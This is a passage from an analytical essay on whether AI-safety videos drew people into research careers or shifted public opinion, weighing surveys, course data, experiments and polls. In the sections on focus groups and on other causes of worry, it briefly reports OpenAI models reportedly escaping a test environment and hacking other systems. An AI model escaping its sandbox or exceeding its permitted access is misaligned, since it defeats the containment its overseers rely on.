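MATS has also asked alumni about timing. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. A survey could ask researchers the same questions about videos, but the answers would be less reliable because researchers would have to imagine several years without an idea, which is harder than imagining one winter without a programme.

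The most recent survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. When they said what the programme had done for them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. The published results do not cover how respondents first heard of AI safety. Even a researcher who first heard of it through a video would have good reason to credit MATS with their job, because a video can't provide help such as a reference.

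BlueDot asks applicants how they heard about its courses. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) breaks down the answers for one round of its AI alignment course. About 60% of the people accepted had come on someone's recommendation, and 15% had come through 80,000 Hours' website or career advisers. Rational Animations, Robert Miles, MATS, the research group GovAI and the Atlas Fellowship together accounted for 5%, so the two video makers accounted for less than that.

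The oldest relevant survey is from early 2021, when AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, asked those people what they needed. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* contains the results and a comment from one of the organisers.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | What it says about videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support, early 2021 | People interested in AI safety, 120 of them on one question | What would help them, and why they weren't working on AI safety | The organiser guessed that half came from Miles's audience |
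| *EA Survey 2022* | People involved in effective altruism | Where they first heard of the movement | Videos were not among the three most common sources |
| MATS, 2023 and 2024 | Scholars in cohorts of 60 and 63 | What they would have done without MATS | Nothing |
| BlueDot, March 2024 | Applicants to its alignment course | Where they heard about the course | Under 5% of those accepted |
| MATS alumni, 2025 | 123 alumni | What MATS had done for them | Nothing reported |

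BlueDot's figure probably understates the videos' influence, because the question was how people found the course, not how they became interested in the field. A viewer who became interested through a video and later found the course on Google would be counted under web search, which brought in 8% of those accepted. A viewer who heard about the course from a friend would be counted under referrals.

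Another complication since July 2025 is that viewers of AI in Context who reach BlueDot through the 80,000 Hours website may answer "80,000 Hours". This would hide the channel's contribution in a category that was already large before the channel existed.

### Rational Animations viewers on BlueDot's course

Jones's retrospective is also the best public evidence on how viewers of a safety-funded studio do when they try to enter the field. Rational Animations had recommended the course, and BlueDot tracked the people who came from Rational Animations. People counted as "highly engaged" if they missed at most one session.

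| Source | BlueDot accepted | Highly engaged | Dropped out | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | Not given | Not given | 30% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | Not given | Not given | 16% |
| Rational Animations | 15% | 45% | 9% | Some |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | 33% | 33% | None |
| Whole course | Not given | 30% | 17% | About 13% |

BlueDot rejected most of the Rational Animations viewers who applied, but those it accepted were more engaged than people from any other source. To count as high-quality, a project had to be new work, well explained and likely to be useful to others in AI safety.

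These percentages probably describe a small group. Jones doesn't give its size, but 45% and 9% would fit 11 people, with five highly engaged and one dropping out. They would also fit 22 or 33 people. If 30% of a population were highly engaged, a random group of 11 would include five or more highly engaged people about one time in five. It is therefore safest to conclude that these viewers did about as well as other participants. The LinkedIn group did worse, but BlueDot had also accepted few people from LinkedIn.

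The low acceptance rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. BlueDot relied mainly on three open questions, and Jones suspects that applicants from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong did well partly because they already shared BlueDot's framing of the work and had thought about how they might contribute. Someone who had only seen a few animated videos would find the questions harder. BlueDot's top rating was a poor predictor of performance. Applicants who received it were only slightly more likely than the rest to submit a high-quality project (14% against 12%), and slightly less likely to be highly engaged.

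Jones also looked up a few rejected BlueDot applicants from all sources and found some who now seemed to be seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already succeeded, whom a count of accepted students would miss.

A course is an early step, though, and many people take an introductory one without changing jobs. Jones judged that evaluating every participant again so soon afterwards would take a lot of time and tell BlueDot little, and pointed instead to a recent follow-up of people who had taken the course in 2022. There is no published follow-up on the 11 people in the Rational Animations group. If all of them had become technical researchers, they would have noticeably enlarged the field, which Drew, Vaughan and colleagues put at about 500 people in 2024. But some of them might have found the field without the studio.

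### One newsletter subscriber for every 49,000 views

The most detailed public record of what viewers did after a video comes from Kurzgesagt, and it predates ChatGPT. In June 2022 the studio released "The Last Human", about the enormous number of people who may live in the future. The video linked to an article by 80,000 Hours on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Lizka (2022), in *Kurzgesagt*, shared the video on a forum for effective altruists, where a reader asked how many people had followed the link. Bella, who works at 80,000 Hours, replied on 4 July with the figures:

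| Step | Number | Views for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 4,200,000 | 1 |
| Clicks to the article | 3,134 | about 1,340 |
| Newsletter subscriptions | 85 | about 49,400 |

About 2.7% of the people who clicked through from the video subscribed. Bella's comment gives 2.24%, perhaps because she divided by a different number of visits. Both figures are well below the site's average of 4.2%.

Some forum members had expected much more. One predicted that the video would inspire thousands of viewers, and another was moved by the warm comments under it. A third pointed out that the newest comments were less positive than the top ones. Several of the admiring comments came from people who had already taken an introductory course on effective altruism or read a book about it, so some of the 85 subscribers may also have known the ideas already.

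Subscribing to a newsletter is a much smaller step than becoming a researcher. The earlier comparison used an invented rate of one career change per 100,000 views for a general video. At that rate, 4.2 million views would produce 42 researchers. About half of the 85 tracked subscribers would have had to change career to account for all of them, which is not believable.

But the tracked figures leave a lot out. They stop about a week after the forum post, though people kept watching the video. They also exclude anyone who watched on a television and later searched for 80,000 Hours, or who clicked, left and came back months later. If the true number of subscribers was ten times higher, 42 researchers would be about 5% of them, which is still high for a general newsletter but no longer absurd.

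The video was also a poor test of recruitment to AI safety because it didn't mention AI. One commenter complained that it covered asteroids, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease but left out "the elephant in the room". A film about AI would probably attract more viewers with relevant skills, and it could link to a course or a list of jobs instead of an essay on moral philosophy.

The response rate also depends on what a video asks viewers to do. When Siliconversations built a whole video around emailing representatives, at least one view in 40 led to an email, by Trazzi's count, compared with one view in 1,340 that led to a click for Kurzgesagt. Sending an email takes much less commitment than changing career, so the higher rate wouldn't carry over to recruitment, but it does show that Kurzgesagt's rate can't safely be applied to every video.

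### Why people name Robert Miles

Everyone in Abramovitch's informal poll named Miles first, and a few said they worked in AI safety at least partly because of his videos. Abramovitch doesn't name these people or say whether they would have found the field some other way. Trazzi, another video maker, says he has met quite a few people in programmes like MATS or at AI safety organisations who told him they discovered AI safety through his podcast, The Inside View.

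The AI Safety Support survey suggests a larger effect for Miles, but it is hard to interpret. The organiser estimated from the timing of responses that half of the respondents came from Miles's audience. Presumably the responses jumped after Miles told his viewers about the survey. If 120 people responded, about 60 came from his audience.

That shows he could get interested people to fill in a form, but not that half of the people entering AI safety in 2021 came from YouTube, because the share depended on who publicised the survey. Many respondents were also not yet in the field, since one question asked why they weren't working on AI safety.

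The organiser also remembered that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they hadn't heard of. A video that pointed them to the right course or reading list could have been useful even if it taught them nothing new about AI.

Miles's audience did not always respond in large numbers. MATS advertised its summer 2023 programme on his YouTube and TikTok channels and expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat. But while applications were still open, its staff wrote in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* that they had "yet to see a massive influx" from those sources or from a Twitter post. The programme drew 461 applicants, and the next one drew 429. The two cohorts had different mentors and took place in different seasons, so the difference of 32 is weak evidence of Miles's effect, but it makes it unlikely that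 he brought in hundreds of applicants.

BlueDot's intake suggests the same. Miles was one of five sources that together supplied 5% of its students, and his share would probably be larger if he dominated recruitment as he dominated Abramovitch's poll. His viewers may have found the course through search or friends, or may have learned enough from him to skip an introduction. Alternatively, he may be well known among people in AI safety without having brought many of them into the field.

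His technical depth could explain why some viewers became researchers. He focuses on how training can go wrong, which is close to what researchers work on, and many of his viewers came from a computer science channel. But these viewers were unusually able to do the work before they saw him, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced them. Rational Animations' film on GPT-2 is a partial test because it is also technical but has no presenter. It came out in January 2024, so many students who saw it will still be at university.

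His early start is at least as good an explanation. Someone who found Miles as a student in 2018 has had time to finish a degree and get a job. There were also few other videos then, so he would have been many people's first contact with the subject. Awareness was still low a few years later. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39% of the close to 100 AI researchers interviewed by the researcher Vael Gates had heard of AI alignment. A new channel today reaches people who have already heard of the risk from the news, so it is harder to credit the channel with introducing them to it.

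Miles also appears on screen under his own name. This probably makes him easier to remember than a studio with 40 staff, and asking people to name a "YouTuber" invites them to think of a person. Regular viewers may also come to trust him in a way they wouldn't trust an animated character. That trust could affect their career choices as well as whom they remember, but nobody has measured this. AI in Context will eventually offer a useful comparison, because Floyd also appears on screen but in films made for a much broader audience.

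I would not base a guess on any one of these, and the evidence is not enough to rank them. A fair comparison would require asking researchers who entered the field in the same year which videos they had seen, when they saw them and what they had planned to do beforehand.

### Whether there is room for more recruits

Even a viewer who joins a research programme because of a video may not add a researcher to the field, since someone else might otherwise have taken the place. The MATS programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026).

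In 2022, one more strong applicant had a good chance of filling a place that would otherwise have gone to someone much weaker. In 2026, that applicant probably displaces someone nearly as good. The gain is then the difference between what the two would contribute, which could be close to zero.

The effect may sometimes be larger. The MATS organisers believe that a small number of scholars account for most of the programme's impact, so one exceptional recruit could justify a video even if it recruited nobody else. In summer 2023, one mentor had 461 applicants to choose from but found nobody good enough and took no scholars. A video might have reached suitable people who hadn't applied.

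But more competition has not obviously produced better researchers. Mentors gave scholars in four recent MATS cohorts almost the same average score, between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, though mentors may have become harder to impress as standards rose. MATS also found that information from application forms explained at most about a quarter of the variation in those scores, so it can't reliably use the forms to identify exceptional applicants who come because of a video.

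This weakens the case for recruiting as many people as possible, at least through programmes like MATS. The objection applies less to viewers who start their own projects or find jobs directly, and it could weaken if the programmes expand.

### Individual cases and other careers

There is no well-documented public case of a named researcher who entered AI safety because of a video by Rational Animations, Kurzgesagt or AI in Context. Rational Animations comes closest, through unnamed students at BlueDot. The public record for Kurzgesagt covers only newsletter subscriptions. 80,000 Hours is in the best position to find cases, but its video team still had no good data on this in December 2025. Cases may well exist, especially among people who watched in 2023 or 2024 and are only now finishing their training.

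An unpublished survey of 70 people might help. It asked which arguments about AI risk had persuaded them, but it may not show where they had come across those arguments. In the comments on the analysis of the 2021 survey, the organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of research hackathons, offered to share it privately.

The effect on non-technical careers is even harder to trace. BlueDot's figures for Rational Animations cover only its alignment course, so they would miss a viewer who wanted to work on policy and applied to its governance course instead. BlueDot's measures of success also suited researchers better than officials. Jones mentions a participant in national security who did an interesting project but couldn't share it, and others in governments or think tanks who skipped the project because they were already doing similar work.

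The clearest non-technical career changes connected with the videos are among the people who make them, such as Rational Animations' staff and the Frame Fellowship's creators. But those jobs came from donors' spending on media, so they aren't evidence that watching a video leads anyone to change career.

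## Whether the videos changed public opinion or political action

A video can succeed without recruiting researchers if it changes voters' minds or gets them to pressure a politician. These effects should be easier to find than career changes, because far more people can send an email than can work on AI safety research. In experiments, a short text or talk about AI risk usually makes people somewhat more worried, at least for a few minutes afterward, and one small YouTube video led to more than 2,000 emails to politicians. But nobody has shown that any of the best-known films changed national opinion, and people had many other reasons to start worrying about AI in the same years.

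### Talks and texts that raise concern

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a 13-minute talk, he answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and had collected counterarguments from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey that the audience took before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

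People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This should encourage makers who want to reach strangers, but the survey had no comparison group. Some people may have raised their answers because they were asked the same question again just after hearing a speaker argue for a high number. The audience was also unusual, with an average estimate before the event about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Even the newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, unlike someone who comes across a film on YouTube's Home page.

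A pilot study by Noah Wilson produced more dramatic figures with less material. In it, 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk, taking about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because Wilson didn't measure participants' views beforehand. Participants judged for themselves how much the reading had changed them, and someone who just agreed with the text could easily report being "more concerned". The first 20 participants were Wilson's friends and family, and there was no control group that read about something else. Of the four texts, a story about gradually losing control scored highest and an explanation of how AI systems take goals literally scored lowest, but the differences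 could be due to chance.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that arguments for AI risk can also make people less worried. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments (including one control), and then estimated the chance again. In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who became less worried also said they found the argument fairly compelling.

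Grace thinks this happened because each argument came with counterarguments. When she removed them, estimates rose slightly overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the average rose by about 1.3%. Some of the movement was probably noise, since people who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, and it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice.

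A film that leaves out objections might therefore do better in a test than films that include them, such as AI in Context's, though its viewers may still find the objections in the comments. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments and still became more worried, but Soares was there to answer them.

### What randomised experiments add

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides much better evidence about cause and effect. It reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential risk. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so a consistent difference between the groups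 must come from the headlines.

The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is roughly equivalent to one person in four moving up one point and nobody else changing. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

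The headlines did not consistently make people worry less about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline and the third experiment did not reproduce it. This is evidence against the idea that people who fear extinction will forget about bias and job losses. It doesn't address Merve Hickok's complaint, which was about how a polarised field affects policymakers.

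*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, they rated AI's effect on society as worse and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. This is very strong evidence that opinion changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

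The results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed people's views about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which is the videos' central claim. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this risk before and after the reading, which would make a small change harder to detect. Still, readers can become gloomier about AI in general without accepting the argument a film is meant to teach.

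The main part of the study is relevant to films that turn AI systems into characters. Some participants read that researchers don't understand how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". The difference in wording had little immediate effect on people's views. If the same is true of pictures, Rational Animations' Apprentice and coaches may make training easier to follow without making viewers more afraid of AI. But a drawn character has a face and a voice, so the result may not apply to animation.

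### Worry and willingness to act

People can become more worried about extinction without wanting to do anything about it. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, called this a "mobilization gap" in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The group proposed to test whether different warnings would lead people to sign a petition or join a campaign.

The group's randomised trial in March 2026 had 3,467 British participants. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder new to AI safety, extinction was the harm that made people least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. Saying one is willing to act is easier than acting, so the trial doesn't show how many people would have gone to a protest or written to a politician.

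This agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests on 1,063 people, in which existential risk came last in every demographic group. The agreement makes it less likely that the Seismic Foundation's stake in the answer explains their result.

These results are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's. A headline about extinction can persuade someone that AI is more dangerous and still give them less reason to act than a headline about their children would. For ControlAI, which campaigns only about extinction, this is a more serious problem than a failure to raise concern. Perhaps it can still do well with a small minority who find extinction most motivating, but an average across the whole public wouldn't show that.

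Film-makers may be able to reduce the problem by telling stories about particular people, such as an elderly mother in a burning building, rather than showing graphs of computing power. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories with identifiable victims did so more than stories told through statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

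The order of the warnings could matter too. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all four groups. It began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are useful for finding a message but too small to show how many voters it would move. Still, the result suggests that a film can discuss catastrophe and hold a sceptical audience if it starts with more familiar problems.

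### The missing test of a film

Most of these experiments used text. One of the few that used videos studied how Americans and Dutch people respond to news articles and videos about extinction from AI. According to *Paper Summary*, every participant answered the same questions before and after, so the study, like the Harvard survey, can't separate the effect of a video from the effect of being asked twice.

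*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that ran from 16 to 27 June 2026, randomly assigned participants to three video conditions, according to its registration. The researchers planned to measure what people expected for jobs and incomes, and whether they supported redistribution and rules on AI. Their main outcomes did not include fear of extinction. There seems to be no published randomised test of a film by Kurzgesagt, Rational Animations or AI in Context.

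The text experiments are a poor substitute for studies of the videos because participants had to read attentively. Hou and colleagues paid each reader $16.50 and discarded the answers of anyone who failed a comprehension test, whereas a YouTube viewer can leave at any time. But a person who chooses to watch a 40-minute film with music and a good presenter might change their opinions more than someone who is paid to read five headlines.

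Viewers' ratings don't show whether the videos changed opinions, because people can enjoy a film without changing their minds. Messinger reports that 97.3% of the people who rated the AI 2027 film on YouTube gave it a like rather than a dislike.

It is also unknown whether the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, Wilson and Grace all measured views in the same session as the reading, and the Harvard audience answered on the same evening. If half of the change disappears within a month, a film's effect on an election depends heavily on its release date. Repeated exposure, as Trazzi describes it, could instead let small changes add up. A filmmaker could begin to test whether the effects last by showing a film to a random half of a survey panel and asking everyone the same questions three months later.

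### Two requests to email a politician

On 30 May 2025, Siliconversations, then a relatively unknown channel, released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a video about emailing representatives. Trazzi credits the video with at least 2,000 emails. With at most 80,000 views, that is a rate of at least 2.5 emails per 100 views.

Rational Animations' film with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many as the Siliconversations video. At the same rate of emails per view, it would have produced 35,000 emails. Trazzi writes in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that the film led to many fewer emails than the Siliconversations video, according to people he spoke to at both organisations. He doesn't give a number, but if there were fewer than 2,000, the film produced less than one email for every 700 views.

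Trazzi thinks the difference came from the request. Siliconversations was "relentless" about asking viewers to send emails. Viewers knew from the title that the task would take 17 seconds, and they heard about it throughout the video. Rational Animations mainly explained the risk, so viewers who left early could miss the request, and those who stayed had to switch from following a story to filling out a form.

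This is a good explanation, but the two videos also had different audiences. A small channel's viewers may be unusually loyal to its presenter. The title probably attracted people who were already willing to do something, whereas a film that YouTube recommends to 1.4 million people will reach many who are only curious. Some viewers may live in countries that the tool doesn't cover. To isolate the effect of the request, someone would need to show similar audiences the same film with different endings.

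The share of viewers who acted may differ from 2.5%, because one person may have sent several emails or watched more than once. The figure is most useful for comparing requests, though results from more than two videos would help. Trazzi suggested that ControlAI publish the traffic from each of its collaborations, and that 80,000 Hours check whether its own films had sent more people to the sites they linked to.

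The emails were also few compared with the number of politicians. If all 2,000 had gone to the US House of Representatives, each of its 435 members would have received about five. That might be enough for an assistant to mention the subject, but a member would hardly take it as a sign of public pressure. A campaign could have more effect by concentrating its emails on a few undecided committee members.

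There is no public evidence that these emails changed a lawmaker's vote or position. If a politician who received the emails later supported a ban on superintelligence, ControlAI's staff might have persuaded them in a meeting instead. ControlAI could use the tool it already has to test the effect, by choosing at random which lawmakers receive emails first and comparing what the two groups say and do before it contacts the rest.

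Trazzi says that an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led many people to sign up for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. But PauseAI's protests have been small. The largest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people, which the organisers called a major step forward.

### How much of the conversation about AI concerns extinction

If films about AI risk dominated public discussion of AI, they should make up a large share of what people watch about it. *Memes > Doom* (2026), by the political scientist Andy Hall, analyses about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026 with more than 2 billion total views. His team found them with keywords that suggested a positive or negative attitude to AI. Language models then sorted the transcripts by attitude and topic, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

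Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one. Most of the first group didn't argue for anything. Their makers were showing off AI-generated memes or explaining how to find a job with a chatbot. Among the videos that resisted AI, weighted by views, the topics were:

| Topic | Share of views |
|---|---|
| Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
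| Job losses | 13% |
| General hostility to AI | 13% |
| Existential risk | 8% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% |

Videos about existential risk had about 45 million views, or 8% of the total. Many of the most popular were clips of well-known people such as Geoffrey Hinton, or summaries of their opinions, so animated and cinematic films probably had only part of those views.

A reply to Hall's analysis gave a total of 271 million views for a set of AI risk channels, six times Hall's figure. Both figures can be right, because Hall counted only videos from 2026 that matched his keywords, while a channel's total normally includes everything it has published. AI in Context's total would include more than 10 million views of the AI 2027 film, which Hall left out because it came from 2025. It would also include videos on other subjects and calm explanations of how training works, which might not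 match a keyword for strong feelings about AI.

Hall's figure is better for estimating how much of the current argument on these platforms is about extinction, while a channel total gives a better idea of its makers' reach over the years. Comparing that total with the rest of the conversation would require counting artists' and comedians' channels in the same way.

Neither figure measures influence. One of Hall's readers objected that he had classified the attitudes of the videos' makers, not their viewers, and that a video praising AI can have a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop". Hall's own results also show that energy and data centres had only 6% of the views for videos that resisted AI, but by September they were among the strongest reasons for Americans' opposition to the industry. A topic with a small share of views on social media can still matter a great deal to voters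 who hear about it elsewhere, for example from neighbours or on their electricity bills.

### What the polls can show

Before the biggest films came out, many people had already told pollsters that AI was an extinction risk. Pollsters have worded the question in very different ways since then, so the answers don't form a single trend.

| When | Who | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
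| 2023 | US public | Is extinction caused by AI moderately likely within 50 years? | 22% thought so | Wilson, citing Rethink Priorities |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 70% agreed | Kestin and Soares, citing YouGov |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | The same | About 40% agreed | Kestin and Soares |

The 70% poll result came a year before Kurzgesagt's film on superintelligence and two years before AI in Context existed, so neither could have caused it. The poll was taken only two months after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk, and it used the statement's exact wording.

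Survey answers about AI risk depend heavily on how much the question suggests. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It estimates that 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. Agreeing that AI is a serious risk takes much less thought than naming it unprompted, so the unprompted question is a better test of whether videos have made people think of the danger. Repeating it every year would also give a more useful trend.

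People can also accept the premises and still worry little. In the 2023 American survey, 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% said they worried little or not at all. Wilson sees this as an opportunity for outreach. It could equally mean that people think the question is for the distant future, or that they expect someone else to deal with it.

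In November 2026, Rob Wiblin cited large majorities who think AI is advancing dangerously fast. People who fund videos hope for this result, but existential risk ranked low in the Seismic Foundation's research, which suggests that many in those majorities had other concerns in mind. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot can give the same answer, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern rises when researchers describe AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

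Ordinary polls couldn't detect the effect of a single film. Even if 5 million American adults watched one and it made a tenth of them newly worried, those 500,000 people would be only about 0.2% of American adults. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. To detect a change of 0.2 points reliably, a pollster would need to question around half a million people before the film and half a million after it.

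A better test would compare towns. ControlAI could use part of its planned advertising budget to promote a film in randomly chosen towns, then poll people there and in towns where the advertisements did not run. This would measure the effect of a promoted film, which may differ from the effect of a film people find on their own.

### Other reasons people became worried

Public opinion can change quickly for reasons that films about AI risk barely mention. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Americans were evenly split into three groups over data centres until February and March 2026, when tracking by three organisations showed a majority turning against them. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres quickly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In the first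 quarter of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Videos about a future superintelligence can't explain much of this shift, because people were objecting to the data centres themselves and to higher electricity bills.

Fear for jobs was another cause throughout, and news about real incidents became more alarming in 2026. Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment that summer. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders, signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. AI Safety Newsletter (2026) published issues on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure and on fears of a "hackpocalypse". A person who became worried in August might have watched a film, read the news or done both, and a poll can't show which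 changed their mind.

The largest rival cause is Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September, which Axios reported had drawn over 110 million views by the next day. AI in Context's first two films had fewer than 12 million views between them by December 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, while the average viewer of the AI 2027 film watched for nine minutes. Lichtenberg at one point treats the 100 million views as 100 million accounts, but one account can produce many views.

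Coxon's argument was not new. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first two days. Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Viewers can dismiss a YouTube presenter as an outsider more easily than someone whose job is to make the technology safe.

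Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had been working on legislation to pause AI development, convened a briefing for senators. Given the timing, Coxon's post explains this attention much better than any film released months earlier. The newsletter later reported that the November midterms had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, but most voters had higher priorities than AI.

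Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why this warning spread when earlier ones had not. The backlash against data centres had made people more willing to believe bad news about AI companies. There may also have been a cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing others repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and a small accident, such as who shares a post first, can start it.

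Films could have contributed to the first of these. Someone who had watched the AI 2027 film a year earlier would have recognised what Coxon was describing and might have been quicker to share it. But the online panic that Axios described suggests that millions of people had not learned of the danger from Kurzgesagt or SciShow. To find out whether viewers helped spread the post, a researcher would have to ask the people who shared it early what they had watched before 8 September. The effect of films released since then will be even harder to isolate, because many people may have looked for them after reading Coxon's warning.
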